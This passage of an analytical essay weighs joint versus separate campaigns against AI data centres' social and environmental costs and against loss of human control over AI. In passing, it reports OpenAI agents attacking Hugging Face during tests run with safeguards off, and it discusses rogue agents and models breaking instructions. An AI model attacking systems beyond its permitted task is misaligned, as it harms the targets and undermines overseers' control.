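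An earlier case suggests that lawsuits might slow development. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without additional safeguards. But OpenAI was also under pressure because of the July attack, so it might have paused anyway. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November. Plaintiffs in another case accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If they win, developers will have more reason to avoid the kind of joint slowdown that some campaigners want.

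### The argument on the left

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Many people on the left thought such warnings distracted from present harms or served as advertising for the industry.

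In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Leigh Phillips (2026) argued that people who dismiss the danger of AI are wrong to do so. Phillips conceded that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, had not come true, but replied that the wolf does eventually come in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Y2K is a doubtful example of a false alarm, since engineers spent years repairing software beforehand.

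Phillips's best evidence against dismissing every danger as advertising is that some of the warnings come from outside AI companies. The governor of the Bank of England has warned about risks to banks' infrastructure, and the UK's AI Security Institute studies cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Their warnings are better evidence that AI can help break into a bank's systems than that it could kill everyone. Phillips accepts that AI could be very dangerous even if extinction is implausible, and a reader could agree with this and still oppose the ban on superintelligence.

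In its caption to the essay's photograph, Jacobin asks how "labor power and state regulation can form a pincer movement" against AI's dangers. A union could bargain over layoffs, and its members in an AI laboratory could refuse to restart a suspicious test. But Jacobin also asks readers not to treat blue-collar workers as class traitors, and some of those workers build data centres for a living.

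A week later Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that AI was already doing immense damage because it was unreliable, not because it was too intelligent. Marcetic described a US military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, which falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to board it, and military aircraft had taken off before officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic also worried about students who let AI do their thinking.

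Marcetic did not dismiss rogue agents or future superintelligence, and said people should find out what had happened at Hugging Face. He and Phillips disagree mainly about emphasis. The ship incident also shows that "present harm" covers more than deployment costs. By the obedience test, the false report was a malfunction, since the analyst presumably wanted an accurate one. A rule requiring someone to check AI-written intelligence before anyone acts on it would address this harm well, but it would not reduce emissions or bring back lost jobs.

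In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, objected that the story of a runaway machine hides the people who own AI companies and decide what their systems may do. He wrote that a small minority has always controlled AI, while everyone else is at its mercy. The harms he listed include lost jobs, surveillance, electricity and water use, climate change, and countries' dependence on American companies that could turn control of a power grid against them. He proposed limiting the owners' power.

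Garzón's argument connects the social and ecological harms better than most of the proposals do, because the same people make the decisions behind both. The claim that people program all of an AI system's internal objectives in advance is less convincing. OpenAI never programmed its agents to attack Hugging Face, and training can reward behaviour that developers did not want. Garzón's point about responsibility does not depend on that claim, since OpenAI still chose to run the tests with its usual safeguards off. But changing who owns the laboratory would not fix the training. A publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of its agents, and a government could power it with gas.

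People outside the left also thought the alarm about extinction was distracting people from economic risks. In his column *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, warned that blindly believing people who say AI could kill everyone could lead people to miss real risks such as economic or social destabilisation. A person can hold this view without being hostile to AI companies, and so might support help for displaced workers but oppose both the superintelligence ban and the data-centre moratorium.

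The writers also disagreed about whose warnings to trust. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that journalists had accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's claims too easily, assuming that the people who build AI must know best. He thought the industry had set the terms of the debate. Building models and judging their effects on society require different expertise. An engineer may know well how often a model breaks its instructions, while an economist may know more about what happens to the people it replaces. A campaign that joined the two concerns would need both kinds of expert.

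### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry.

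Britain wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's proposed terms. The compact would also cover beneficial use of AI, which could include jobs and energy, but the terms announced so far would not limit emissions or protect workers.

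These terms are fairly well suited to cases where AI systems depart from their instructions. If incidents had to be reported, for example, the Australian government might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner. But human control does little to reduce the social and ecological costs of deployment, because a gas-fired data centre still pollutes and a chatbot still replaces staff when a company has complete control over them. Human control might not prevent gradual disempowerment either, unless the compact required people to keep the knowledge and influence they need to use it.

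Governments that disagree about economic growth may find a narrow compact easier to accept. Britain has itself encouraged data-centre construction through "AI growth zones" since 2025, and the G20 also includes China, Saudi Arabia and the United States. But agreement is far from certain. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

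### Whether to campaign together

The main reason to join the two concerns is to gain supporters, but the gain depends on how much the two groups overlap. Suppose 50% of voters want fewer data centres and 40% want a ban on superintelligence. A campaign that attracted everyone in either group would reach 90% of voters if nobody wanted both, but only 50% if everyone who wanted the ban also wanted fewer data centres. A single bill containing both demands is riskier, because people who like one may reject the other. If only voters who wanted both supported the bill, it would have at most 40% support and possibly none. Polls show that both worries are common, but not how many people would support both remedies.

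AI has already produced some unusual political alliances. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had united against data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, covers both jobs and control and has sponsors from both parties. Politicians can also link the concerns in an argument without putting them in the same bill. Sanders' *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* warned about the economy, the environment and a superintelligence that could replace humans in controlling the planet.

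Joining the two concerns can give people worried about losing control of AI some local leverage. A town council can refuse permission for a data centre but has no say over how a company trains its models. If residents and opponents of advanced AI work together, each proposed data centre gives them a chance to slow AI development. But a developer could win over the residents by buying wind power and lowering their electricity bills, then use the data centre to train whatever model it liked.

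Another argument for joining is that both groups face the same companies, although those companies' leaders do not oppose both groups equally. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that some chief executives supported slowing development so that safety measures could catch up. They would probably be much less willing to stop building data centres. A campaign only about control might therefore gain some powerful allies, but anyone who shares Garzón's view of AI's owners would distrust a campaign that relied on them.

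Potential allies also disagree about how much AI they want. Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and some people who fear superintelligence work for AI companies. Environmental campaigners may want far fewer data centres, whatever they are used for. Unions and environmentalists had a similar problem after they marched together against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999. By 2001 the Teamsters, a large American union, supported oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge that environmentalists wanted to protect. But the BlueGreen Alliance, founded in 2006 by the environmental group Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers union, has lasted for many years.

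A joint campaign also means that a mistaken claim about one concern can damage the credibility of the other. Someone who hears that every chatbot question is terrible for the climate, then learns how little electricity a typical text prompt uses, may distrust the same campaign's warnings about bioweapons. Likewise, if campaigners predicted an AI takeover by a certain year and it did not happen, people might distrust their claims about the climate. Separate campaigns limit this damage and make success easier to define, since a company can show that it has cut emissions without proving that its next model is safe.

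There is little evidence on which approach works better. By the end of November Congress had passed none of Sanders's bills, the lawsuit was still at an early stage and Britain had yet to negotiate its compact. Narrower measures have had more success, such as California's law on catastrophic risks and the EU's separate rules on data centres' energy use. But they require much less of companies than a ban on superintelligence would, and that alone could explain their success. A fairer test would be a modest law that combined the two concerns, for example by requiring developers to publish their energy use and safety test results.

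Public Citizen runs separate campaigns on the two issues, which avoids some of these problems. If the court rejects its arguments about runaway AI, its arguments against gas-fired data centres will be no weaker. But separate campaigns also let politicians accept one demand and reject the other. In 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks and vetoed its bill on data centres' water use.
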